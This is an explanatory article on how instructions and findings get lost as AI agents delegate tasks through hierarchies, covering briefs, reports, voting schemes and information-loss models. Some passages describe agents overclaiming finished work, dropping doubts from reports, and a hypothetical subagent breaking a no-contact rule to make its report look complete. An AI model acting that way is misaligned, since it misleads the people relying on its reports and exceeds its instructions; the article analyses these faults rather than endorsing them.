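# Miscommunication in Hierarchies of AI Agents: How Delegated Tasks Fail Between Levels

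## How a team of AI agents divides a task and reassembles it

In a hierarchical multi-agent system, one AI program takes a task from a person, divides it among other programs, and combines their results into an answer. People use such systems to write software, search the web and review documents. Because the programs pass work to each other mostly as written text, the system can fail in a way that a program working alone does not. An instruction can lose a detail on its way down the hierarchy, or a result can lose a caveat on its way up, and the final answer can be wrong even though every program did its own part competently.

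Each program is an *agent*: a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that acts in steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it judges the task done. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The agent at the top, the *orchestrator*, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A *subagent* receives one part with a written instruction, the *brief*, and sends back a *report*, usually a summary of its work.

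An orchestrator and its subagents form a system with two *levels*. If a subagent starts its own subagents, they form a third. Belcic and Stryker's *What are hierarchical AI agents?* describes how the agents in the middle of such systems turn broad goals into specific directives and consolidate the reports from below. These agents therefore rewrite the text passing in both directions. A *handoff* is any transfer of work through a written message, and a *hop* is one transfer of information from one agent to the next. A fact discovered by a third-level agent takes two hops to reach the orchestrator.

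### Why split a task at all

For many tasks, a single agent is the better choice. The main reason to split a task among several is the *context window*, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Everything an agent reads ends up there, including search results, error messages and its own abandoned attempts. Problems start well before the window is full. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's programming agent Codex, describes two: context pollution, where intermediate output buries the useful information, and context rot, where performance falls as less relevant text piles up. Delegating a subtask puts its intermediate output in another agent's window.

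Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to diagnose a technical fault and also look up an order. The order history runs to more than 2,000 tokens, the word fragments into which models split text. A subagent reads all of it and returns the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Delegation is useful here because the orchestrator doesn't have to read the full history. It is also risky, because the subagent leaves out at least 95% of the text and has to choose what to keep without knowing everything the orchestrator will need it for.

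Some direct evidence suggests that a clean context helps. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, gave agents three hard programming tasks, each to rebuild an existing program. One agent resumed the same long conversation after every stop. In the comparison runs, a new session with an empty conversation periodically took over the code. The fresh sessions made faster early progress on all three tasks, with both generations of model tested. But a single agent can also be restarted with an empty conversation, so the result supports clean contexts more than hierarchies.

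Another reason to divide a task is that agents can work in parallel. Anthropic's research system could name the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500 because its subagents searched for different companies at the same time, while a single agent searching for one company after another failed. Parallel work often improves thoroughness more than speed. According to Anthropic, a team can take longer overall than a single agent because it does much more computation, typically using 3 to 10 times as many tokens.

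Dividing a task also lets agents specialise. An agent with 20 or more tools tends to pick the wrong one, and some jobs need conflicting instructions, such as being patient with customers and strict about code. Separate agents can each have a short list of tools and one consistent set of instructions. They can also run on different models, with a cheaper one handling routine searches.

### How common hierarchies are in 2026

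By March 2026 the pattern was "widely supported in coding agents", according to the software developer Willison (2026), who listed products that support it. OpenAI turns subagents on by default in current versions of Codex and also offers them in ChatGPT Work, where the highest setting, Ultra, lets ChatGPT delegate without being asked. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation and 20 subagents running at once by default. The orchestrator in Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a Chinese product, can direct up to 300 subagents.

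Ordinary use stays far below these limits. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) analysed 354 runs of each of several coding agents and found that they delegated more on harder tasks, but Codex averaged only one to three active subagents at its peak. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 450 programmer-defined subagents in 131 software projects, with a median of two per project. Models also differ in how readily they delegate. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), models could choose whether to use subagents on a set of file-review tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44, while Claude Opus 5 appears not to use them unless asked.

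### One cycle, step by step

In an invented example of the cycle, a company needs a hosted database for its customer records, and four suppliers, A to D, offer one. An employee asks an orchestrator to compare the suppliers and recommend one, to exclude any that store data outside the EU, and not to contact any of the suppliers. The exclusion and the ban on contact are *constraints*, requirements that limit what an agent may do or what counts as an acceptable result.

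**Reading the request.** Before it creates any subagents, the orchestrator has the employee's exact words and any earlier conversation, in which the employee may have mentioned that the company's lawyers insist on EU storage.

The orchestrator splits the task into three subtasks: prices, storage locations and reliability. Products differ in how much of this they leave to the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that in Codex the model decides when to start a subagent, what to assign it and when to collect the result, whereas OpenCode, another coding agent, offers a fixed set of roles and enforces limits on what each may do. In either case, the orchestrator divides the work before it knows what the subagents will find. Suppose supplier A's advertised price applies only to its American data centre. The pricing subagent may find the price and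 the storage subagent the location, but neither has a reason to connect them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck because it has to notice such dependencies and pass the relevant information between subagents.

**Writing the briefs.** Anthropic says a good brief contains an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The brief is most of what the subagent will know about the task. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts with an empty context window and receives its own standing instructions, the brief and usually the project's instruction files. It does not receive the conversation with the user or the files that the orchestrator has already read. If the user stated a rule only in conversation, the brief must repeat it for the subagent to receive it, and Anthropic advises users to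 have such rules restated. In the example, all three briefs have to include the ban on contacting suppliers.

Claude Code can give a subagent the whole conversation by starting it as a "fork", and OpenAI's developer tools let the orchestrator choose how much of its context to pass on. Both bring back some of the clutter that delegation was supposed to remove. Sometimes a lack of context is useful. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh subagent for reviewing finished work because it does not share the assumptions of the agent that did it.

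**Doing the work.** The subagent now has more information about its part of the task than the orchestrator, whose context doesn't include the price lists, contracts and help pages the subagent reads or the dead ends it runs into. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the orchestrator could not redirect a subagent mid-task, and the subagents could not coordinate with each other. Newer products have loosened both limits. Orchestrators in Claude Code and in OpenAI's tools can send corrections to a running subagent, and in OpenAI's system for building agents, the whole team can work on the same files. But a Claude Code subagent, unless it is a fork, still has no tool for asking the user a question. If it is unclear whether backups count as "data", the storage subagent has to guess or pass the question up.

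During long subtasks, the software replaces an agent's working record with a summary so that the agent can continue. This is called *compaction*. OpenAI's tools compact each agent's record separately. A subagent may therefore write its report from a summary of its own notes.

The subagent condenses its findings into a final message, and the orchestrator receives only that message. The pages the subagent read and the searches it ran stay in its own record. The orchestrator can often ask for more, since Claude Code can reopen most finished subagents with their full history, but a report that reads smoothly gives it no reason to ask.

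**Combining the reports.** The orchestrator has the user's request and three reports, but not the evidence behind them. It reconciles contradictions, may send out another round of briefs, and writes the recommendation. People outside the system may see even less. In OpenAI's tools, the messages between agents are encrypted, so a developer can trace which agent wrote to which but cannot directly read the brief.

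When the orchestrator delegates part of the work to an ordinary subagent, no agent sees both the user's exact words and the raw evidence for that part. The subagent depends on the brief to learn what the user asked for, and the orchestrator depends on the report to learn what the subagent found.

### Three faults in the example

In the first fault, the subagent reads its subtask too narrowly. The brief asks where each supplier stores customer data, but the storage subagent looks up only the location of the live database. Supplier B runs its live database in Dublin and keeps its backups in Virginia. The report lists B under "Ireland", which is true but incomplete, so B stays in the comparison although the user's rule excludes it.

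The EU rule can also turn into a preference. In its brief to the pricing subagent, the orchestrator asks for a shortlist of good-value suppliers, "ideally with EU storage". Supplier C is by far the cheapest, but it stores everything in the United States, so it fails the user's requirement. The subagent follows the brief, weighs C's location against its price, and puts C at the top.

The last fault occurs as results pass back up the hierarchy. The storage subagent finds an undated marketing page advertising European hosting for supplier D, but nothing in D's contract terms confirms it. The subagent writes "probably EU, could not confirm" in its working notes but only "D: EU" in its report. The orchestrator cannot see the doubt and recommends D with confidence. Something similar happens in real products. Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", according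 to Anthropic documentation quoted by Smyth and colleagues.

These answers would look normal to the employee, because the table is complete and every supplier has a location. To find the mistakes, somebody would have to compare the briefs with the request and the reports with the subagents' records.

### Failures that are not miscommunication

A subagent's wrong result can come from a failure of communication, from incapacity, or from a goal that differs from the user's. Suppose the employee discovers that a subagent contacted supplier A, against instructions. If the brief never mentioned the ban, communication failed, because one agent had information that would have changed what another agent did and the information did not arrive intact. If the brief stated the ban clearly, but the subagent filled in an online price calculator without realising that the form goes to A's sales team, the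 cause was incapacity, meaning that the agent was too weak for its subtask. If the subagent had the rule in its brief and could tell that the form would break it, but sent the form anyway because a personal quote would make its report look more complete, it was pursuing a different goal from the user's.

An investigator can tell these causes apart by rerunning the subtask with the missing information supplied. If the fault disappears, communication was the problem. If it persists, the cause is more likely a lack of ability or a conflicting goal, and the subagent's record may show which. The categories overlap somewhat, because a weak agent can misread a brief that a stronger one would follow. A reasonable convention is to count a fault as miscommunication if a clearer brief to the same agent would have prevented it.

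In some systems it is easier to tell whether a subagent failed because it was less capable than the orchestrator. OpenAI's tools give every agent in a team the same model, the same tools and a statement that all of them are "equally intelligent and capable". If a subagent in such a team fails at something the orchestrator could have done from the original request, a difference in ability is an unlikely explanation, though the subtask may be too hard for both. When an orchestrator delegates to a cheaper model, as Claude Code permits, the subagent may have failed because it is less capable.

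False reports are harder to classify. Smyth and colleagues compared what agents claimed to have reviewed with the record of what they had opened. In about four in five incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap. The researchers deliberately did not infer intent. Carelessness would produce such a report, and so would training that rewards agents for appearing to finish. A stricter report format may fix carelessness, but an agent that gains from appearing to finish can fill in the stricter format falsely too.

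## The case that reliable systems can be built from small delegated tasks

Some researchers regard faults like those in the supplier example as an engineering problem. Engineers already build dependable systems from undependable parts. For example, a digital message can get through a noisy line intact because the sender adds redundant data, which the receiver uses to correct errors. Similarly, if each subtask in a hierarchy is small enough to check, and several agents attempt it separately, the system should catch most mistakes before they reach the next agent. This idea predates today's agents and was first proposed to address a question about supervision.

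### A tree of small questions

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an imaginary arrangement called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and can put further questions to a machine, which answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine to consult. In effect, the person is consulting copies of themselves, who can consult more copies, and so on. For example, a person asked whether a mathematical conjecture is true might see that it would follow from three smaller results and ask about each of them. Each copy either proves its result or splits it again. The questions have to get smaller at each level, because if each copy merely passed its question on, the chain would never end and nobody would do any work.

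Christiano wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale" because one person can neither do them nor judge well whether someone else has done them. Designing a city's transit system is an example. The results take years to appear, and an AI system judged by a quicker measure, such as user satisfaction, may raise that measure without improving transit. But a person who can't judge the whole plan may still be able to judge an estimate of maintenance costs, or of waiting times on one route. If the task is split into a tree of such questions, people can inspect every step, and the person at the top only has to combine a few answers.

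Their method, Iterated Amplification, uses the tree to train a model. A person answers questions with help from several copies of the current model, and the model then learns to produce the team's answers on its own. Copies of the improved model help the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The team can be inefficient as long as it does slightly better than one copy alone, and office politics don't hinder cooperation among the copies.

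Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, a table shows where a shuffle moves each of 64 items, and the question is where an item ends up after, for example, 32 shuffles. The question splits into two steps, finding where the item is after 16 shuffles and then where 16 more move it from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The researchers noted that the experiments could not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, because a hand-written algorithm did the splitting. Even on these toy problems, accuracy dropped slightly with each extra layer of questions, because an answer depended on several answers below it.

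### How errors multiply, and what voting does about it

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps succeed is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

If three agents attempt each step separately and the system takes the majority answer, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right another 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The chance of completing the chain rises to about 57%, or about 84% with five agents per step.

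This gain depends entirely on the agents making different mistakes. If the three attempts always err together, each step still succeeds 90% of the time and the chain 12%, despite three times as many attempts. An average can also hide steps that always fail. An agent that never fails on 18 of the steps and always fails on the other two is right 90% of the time, but it never finishes the job, however many times it votes. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each agent independently chooses the right answer on a step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

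Christiano called this kind of repair *reliability amplification*. Delegation makes a team more capable but less reliable. If an answer depends on ten helpers and each has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, nearly 10% of answers will rest on a bad contribution, and another level of delegation multiplies the risk again. Christiano therefore proposed replacing each helper with a group of three, who discuss the question, each propose an answer, and vote on which proposals are acceptable. If one member goes wrong and the other two can recognise good answers, they outvote the bad member, so the group fails mainly when two members go wrong at once.

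Whether this is enough depends on how reliable the helpers are to begin with. Suppose each answer depends on ten helpers, each helper is replaced by a majority vote of three, and errors are independent. An error rate of 1% then falls to about 0.3% after one level of delegation and 0.03% after two. But an error rate of 5% grows to 7% and then 13%, and the break-even point is about 3.5%. In its strongest form, then, the view is that errors do multiply, but below some threshold correction outpaces multiplication, so a deeper hierarchy can be more reliable than a shallow one.

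Christiano also saw why this is harder for agents than for ordinary computers. Correct machines agree on a calculation because it has one right answer, but an open question can have many good answers. Suppose 99 of 100 possible answers are good and each agent picks one at random. Their answers will rarely match, and voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1% unless the agents can recognise good answers that differ from their own.

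Voting also gives less protection when agents are choosing between plans. If three agents have different plans and the group adopts one of them, it then depends on the agent who understands it. To keep the protection of voting, the agents have to agree on a shared plan that is complete enough for any of them to continue from, which itself requires a good handoff.

Copies of one agent are also likely to share its weaknesses. In *universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano uses copies of himself as an example. If a clever argument can persuade one copy to sabotage a project, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten.

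### Ought's experiments with people

The research organisation Ought (2018) wanted to know whether people can think in this piecemeal way. It worked on *factored cognition*, which means splitting the work of answering a hard question into small, mostly context-free pieces that people can supervise without knowing the whole problem.

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. Most of the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Software showed each participant one small piece of the problem, usually for 90 seconds, which the participant could answer or split into subquestions for others. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with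 practice and more time. It concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

A looser experiment, Relay, used mathematical programming puzzles. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed notes and code to the next. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work, and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one puzzle, and a one-line bug was still there at the end. It was hard to both understand the program and find the mistake in ten minutes. Some players spent their whole turn reading what earlier players had written. Players got further when somebody had left a clear next step that they could understand without the rest of the puzzle.

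The result of four out of 40 is weak evidence against splitting tasks, because only 25 of the puzzles had five or more attempts and some players could not have solved such puzzles alone with unlimited time. Relay also imposed little structure. Players inherited an unfinished job, whereas in HCH they would each receive a small question of their own. The experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the harm a bad handoff does, since the players who had to reconstruct the problem from a long document had little time left to work on it.

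Ought then turned from solving problems to checking other people's solutions. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a weak judge, who could read at most 650 characters, supervised experts who had read a whole text. In a related experiment, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and make true and false claims about them. An expert backed each claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

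Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. When they saw the fullest arguments, and the rule for combining their judgments was tuned afterwards to give the best result, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. People who each saw a fragment could therefore do some useful checking together. But the result was fragile, because under a different, equally reasonable rule, the share of accepted claims that were true fell from about 90% to 60%.

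The mistakes often involved context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review showed that they were immature adults, but that evidence was scattered through the text and no short quotation could convey it. Judges also often missed gaps in the evidence. Under one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. The orchestrator that reads "D: EU" in the supplier example faces the same problem.

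### Summarising books in stages

OpenAI ran the first large test of the idea with a language model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, whose context window held 2,048 tokens, to summarise books that were often longer than 100,000 words. Software cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Each stage shortened the text by a factor of 5 to 10. The model's input also included its summaries of earlier parts of the book, to preserve some continuity.

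The method worked for supervision as Christiano, who helped manage the project, had hoped. Raters could judge summaries at a single stage without reading the book. The team estimated that collecting judgments of whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much. A reader who doubted a statement in the final summary could also trace it through the stages to the original passage.

The summaries were mediocre. Wu and colleagues tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen, and people who had read the books rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the output of any single stage, which the researchers attributed to errors accumulating across stages. When rating a single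 stage, raters compared each summary only with the text the model was given, so if a lower stage introduced an error, the stage above could summarise it faithfully and earn a good rating.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the chapter as a whole makes clear that he wants a dance. GPT-3 was given only the passage and described a marriage proposal. Current models are far stronger, so GPT-3's scores are out of date, but a stronger model given only that passage would lack the same context. Wu and colleagues also worried that themes that build slowly, such as growing resentment, could be lost because each hint is too small to include in a chapter summary.

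### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for this view comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025), in which language models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would normally go wrong about a thousand moves in.

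Their system, MAKER, gave each agent a single move. For every move it kept collecting answers until one answer was ahead of every other by a margin of *k* votes. If an agent is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

*p*^k / (*p*^k + (1 − *p*)^k).

This rule does much better than a fixed panel of three. In the 20-step job with 90% accuracy per step, requiring a three-vote lead gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the whole chain right 97% of the time, against 57% for the panel. It takes only about 3.7 attempts per step on average, because the extra attempts go to steps where agents disagree.

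The lead required for a vote to be decided grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the rule also works for long tasks. If agents make one error in 1,000 moves, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of a perfect million-move solution, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. But each step has to be tiny, because two agents rarely produce exactly the same long run of moves, and a winner then takes many more attempts to emerge. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

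With a lead of three votes required to settle each move, MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. To check that errors were close to independent, the team had first run the same 10,000 moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. The system also discarded overlong or badly formatted answers because they were a sign of a confused agent, and confused agents tended to fail on the same moves. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer won.

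The puzzle suited the method in several ways. The prompt contained the winning strategy, so no agent had to make a plan or decide how to split the task. Each agent also received the positions of the disks and the previous move, which was all it needed, because earlier moves have no bearing on the next one. A brief for this puzzle can therefore be short and complete, which is rarely true of a brief about suppliers or software. Every move had one right answer in a fixed notation, so the software could count votes by matching text. Nearly all the moves were also about equally easy.

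Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested whether agents can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. They left open which important problems are hard to split this way. In early trials on multiplying large numbers, agents also proposed ways to split the problem and voted on them, and the team called the results promising. The main experiment does show that a chain of agents need not fail just because it is long. Information arrived intact after more than a million hops because each message held everything that mattered and the system corrected errors at every step.

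*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of the general principle that splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can keep the final error rate close to zero, even in a deep network. However, its mathematical analysis covers missing contributions but not messages that are persuasive and wrong.

### When every attempt fails at the same step

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) got a different result in *LEAD*, a follow-up study that used another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They again put the winning strategy in the prompt, gave each agent one move, and required a lead of three votes. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the method failed once there were more than 11 pieces on each side, though a game with 12 a side takes only 168 moves.

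The difference came from how the errors were distributed. In the Tower of Hanoi, they were rare and evenly spread. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. On those moves, the agents kept agreeing on the same wrong answer, so extra votes did not correct it. Each agent saw only the current position, so it could not tell that an earlier move had been wrong, and the game never recovered.

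Pushkin and Abbé fixed part of the problem by restoring some context. When the first votes on a move disagreed, their system had agents play eight moves ahead, so that a bad choice could lead to a contradiction that an agent could notice. With this change, o4-mini reached 13 pieces a side. Looking ahead does not help when the first votes are unanimous and wrong, because the system then accepts the move immediately. They also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, so a panel of several models might do better than many copies of one. The smallest possible subtask is not always the best one. With GPT-5.2 on the harder games, letting the model make as many moves as it could before restarting worked better than one move per agent without voting.

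### What has to be true for this to work

The view assumes that a fixed rule can always combine the right answers to a problem's parts into the right answer to the whole. Theorists still use this assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which studies how two AI systems could argue before a judge with limited time, covers only problems that have such a rule. The Tower of Hanoi meets this condition, but the comparison of suppliers meets it only if somebody has thought of all the parts, including the link between supplier A's price and its American data centre.

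Someone must also be able to specify each part without handing over the whole context. The SAT passages and the film reviews show how much work that can take, and in *Pride and Prejudice* a single word depended on the rest of the chapter.

Errors must also be at least partly independent, which is the hardest condition to meet for miscommunication. Suppose three subagents receive the same brief asking where supplier B stores customer data. If one misreads a table, the other two will outvote it. But if the brief doesn't mention backups, all three may check only the live database and answer "Ireland", missing any backups stored elsewhere. Voting corrects slips that agents make within a subtask, but it does much less about a fault in the brief, because every agent works from the same one. To make the attempts more independent, the orchestrator would have to vary the wording of the brief or have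 agents write their own briefs from the user's original request.

Finally, somebody has to be able to check the answers. If every question splits into ten and the tree is six levels deep, there are a million questions at the bottom, too many to check them all. A workable system has to find the few answers worth checking, which is easier when each one comes with its evidence. The answer "D: EU" gives the orchestrator no evidence to examine. If the brief had required a quotation from the supplier's contract, the subagent would have had none to give, and the orchestrator could have seen that the evidence was missing.

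## The case that every added level loses information

The million-move Tower of Hanoi run worked because a short message could hold everything the next agent needed. Critics of hierarchies doubt that ordinary work fits into such messages. An agent that has spent an hour on a program has made dozens of small choices and observations, and it will write down only a few. On this view, every handoff passes on less than the sender knew, so a system with more levels loses more.

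### Cognition's warning about unstated decisions

A well-known statement of the view came from Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin. In *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) set out two principles: agents should share context, and actions carry implicit decisions.

*Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the company's position, illustrates the first with an example. An orchestrator has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird and assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first subagent misreads its subtask and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second produces a bird that doesn't look as if it belongs in a game. The orchestrator then has to combine the two mistaken pieces.

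Copying the user's request into both briefs is often not enough to fix this, because the request only partly determines what the subtask means. By the time an orchestrator delegates, it has usually talked with the user, called tools and settled several questions, all of which affect how a subagent should read its brief.

The second principle applies even when every subagent understands its brief. Suppose one subagent writes the part of a program that saves appointments and another writes the part that displays them. The first saves times in the customer's local time zone, but the second assumes they are in universal time. Each choice is reasonable, but neither subagent notices that it has made one, so neither reports it and the program shows the wrong hour.

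*Why Cognition Does Not Use Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a set of notes on the company's reasoning, recommends giving subagents everything the main agent saw, including the full history of its actions. This would address the first problem but clutter the context. It wouldn't address the second, because subagents working at the same time still couldn't see each other's choices, and so would produce clashing styles, incompatible interfaces and duplicated code. Cognition's argument is therefore as much against parallel work as against extra levels.

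Ten months later the company changed its position. Yan (2026) wrote in *Multi-Agents* that "a lot has changed since then," and Cognition (2026) announced that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a guide for company founders, the new rule is that extra agents may research or review as long as only one agent writes. The rule is sensible, since two agents that only read can't leave incompatible code behind. But an agent that does research still has to report what it found, and the rule doesn't prevent that report from leaving something out.

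### Why a reader cannot recover what a report omits

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that no arrangement of agents passing messages can beat one ideal decision-maker who sees everything they saw. When an orchestrator makes a decision from a subagent's report, an ideal agent with all the underlying evidence could write the same report and make the same decision from it, so it can always do at least as well. It can do better if the report left out something useful.

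In the supplier comparison, suppose the storage subagent writes "EU" for two kinds of supplier. For half of them it found a contract clause, and 95% of these store data in the EU. For the other half it found only a marketing page, and the true share is 55%. An orchestrator that sees only "EU" can't work out which kind it has, however long it reasons, so the best probability it can assign is 75%. If the user wants at least 90% certainty, the orchestrator has to either reject the well-documented suppliers along with the doubtful ones or accept them all.

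Ao and colleagues also showed how to measure the loss. If *Y* is the right answer, *H* the sender's evidence and *M* the message, then under the logarithmic rule for scoring probability forecasts the loss is

I(*Y*; *H* | *M*),

which is the information about *Y* that remains in the evidence once the reader has the message. In the supplier example it comes to 0.17 bits per supplier. Along a chain of agents that receive no new evidence, the losses add up. None of them can be negative, so a later agent can't make up for an earlier omission. But a loss can be zero if the message keeps everything that matters to the decision. The proof therefore shows that an extra level of this kind can't help an ideal reader. It doesn't show that every level must do harm.

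This argument also explains why some checks are more useful than others. A reviewer who only rereads the report is limited to what it contains, but one who runs a test or opens the contract brings in new evidence and can get past that limit. In one of the experiments, a model answered multiple-choice questions about 200 invented entities. It scored 24.3% from memory, about what guessing would give, and 82.7% when it could look the entities up.

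### A relay of five agents

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Ao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on 200 general-knowledge questions with four possible answers each. A single agent got 90.7% right. Accuracy fell to 41.2% when the question passed through a relay of two agents. It was 43.5% with three agents and 22.5% with five, slightly worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

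The design made the task unusually hard. The first agent saw the question and the options but was told to write two or three paragraphs analysing the question without answering it. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, not the original question. Few real orchestrators would tell an agent to withhold its answer and then ask the next agent to choose among options it might not have. Almost three-quarters of the total drop also came at the first handoff, and three agents did no worse than two. The result illustrates what can happen when a message leaves out essential information, but it isn't an estimate of what a working product loses at each level.

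The format of the message made a large difference. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent relay scored 58.1% when it passed on prose and 75.2% when it passed on a probability for each option. Part of this gain may have little to do with format, though, because an agent that has to give probabilities has in effect answered the question.

In October 2026 Ao and colleagues published a heavily revised version without the relay experiment. It examines how much rereading a report will save when the orchestrator can go back to the original records, which is a more realistic case. Suppose two service providers each have one free slot out of 100, numbered 00 to 99, and a job needs both of them in the same slot. Each provider's subagent may report only one digit of its free slot. If both report the first digit and the digits match, ten slots are still possible, and the orchestrator may need ten checks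 to find out whether the providers agree. If one reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one shared slot is possible, and two checks are enough. Both pairs of reports are equally short and accurate, but the second is more useful because its designer had the orchestrator's question in mind.

The ability to go back for missing information weakens the case against hierarchies, since an omission then means extra work rather than a permanent loss. But it helps only if the orchestrator detects that something is missing. It can do so in the slots example, because one digit is plainly incomplete, but "D: EU" looks like a finished answer.

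### A formula for what reaches the top

Ao and colleagues' proof doesn't establish how much information a typical level loses. Rong He (2026) tried to estimate this in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*. The paper's model starts with a task that needs *N* separate findings, such as facts looked up or files read, and calculates how many of them are still present when the top agent writes its answer.

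An agent with *b* items in front of it passes on each one with probability

*r*(*b*) = *C* *b*^(−δ).

Here *C* is the chance that an agent passes on an item when it has only that one. The exponent δ (delta) describes crowding, with a larger δ meaning that an item's chance of being passed on falls faster as the agent receives more items. If δ were 0, the number of other items would make no difference.

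A single agent that reads all *N* findings passes on *N* × *C* *N*^(−δ), or *C* *N*^(1−δ), of them. With a second level, √*N* subagents read √*N* findings each, and the orchestrator reads their √*N* reports. Each agent reads fewer items, but a finding has to survive twice, and the chance that it does is (*C* (√*N*)^(−δ))² = *C*² *N*^(−δ). The crowding term *N*^(−δ) is unchanged, and the only difference is a second factor of *C*. With *k* levels, each agent reads *N*^(1/*k*) items, a finding has to survive *k* times, and the factor becomes *C*^*k*.

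A hierarchy also needs briefs, which a single agent doesn't. If a subagent understands its brief with probability μ (mu), a system with *k* levels multiplies the result by μ once for each of its *k* − 1 steps down. The expected number of findings that reach the top is then

*Y* = *C*^*k* μ^(*k*−1) *N*^(1−δ).

He estimated *C* at 0.571, μ at 0.939 and δ at 0.34. For a task with 100 findings, *N*^0.66 is about 21. One agent working alone would retain about 12 findings, an orchestrator with subagents about 6, and a three-level system about 3. Each added level loses 46% of the findings that would otherwise be retained.

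In the model, splitting a task loses more findings than giving it to one agent, even though each agent does work better with less to read, which is the usual argument for splitting. A subagent with 10 findings passes on each with a probability of 26%, against 12% for an agent with 100. But each finding then has to get through the orchestrator, which has 10 reports to read and also passes on 26%. The chance of getting through both levels is under 7%, even before counting losses from misunderstood briefs.

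The formula has an exception if agents can summarise up to, say, eight items with almost no loss. *C* is then close to 1 in that range, and a hierarchy in which no agent receives more than eight items loses very little. He advises giving each agent as many items as it can summarise nearly without loss.

### How far to trust the numbers

*C* is the weakest of the three estimates because it comes from what agents did immediately after a web search, not from subagents' reports. In 550 cases the search returned a single result, and 57% of the time the agent's next turn mentioned it, either by its address or by distinctive words from its title. An agent that ignored a useless result therefore counts as having lost a finding. So does an agent that came back to the result later, which it could do because the text was still in its context. A subagent that found the one fact it was sent for would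 presumably report it much more often than 57% of the time.

The size of the loss depends heavily on *C*. If *C* were 0.9 and the other values stayed the same, a second level would reduce the number of delivered findings by 15% instead of 46%. A task with 100 findings would deliver about 16 with two levels and 19 with one.

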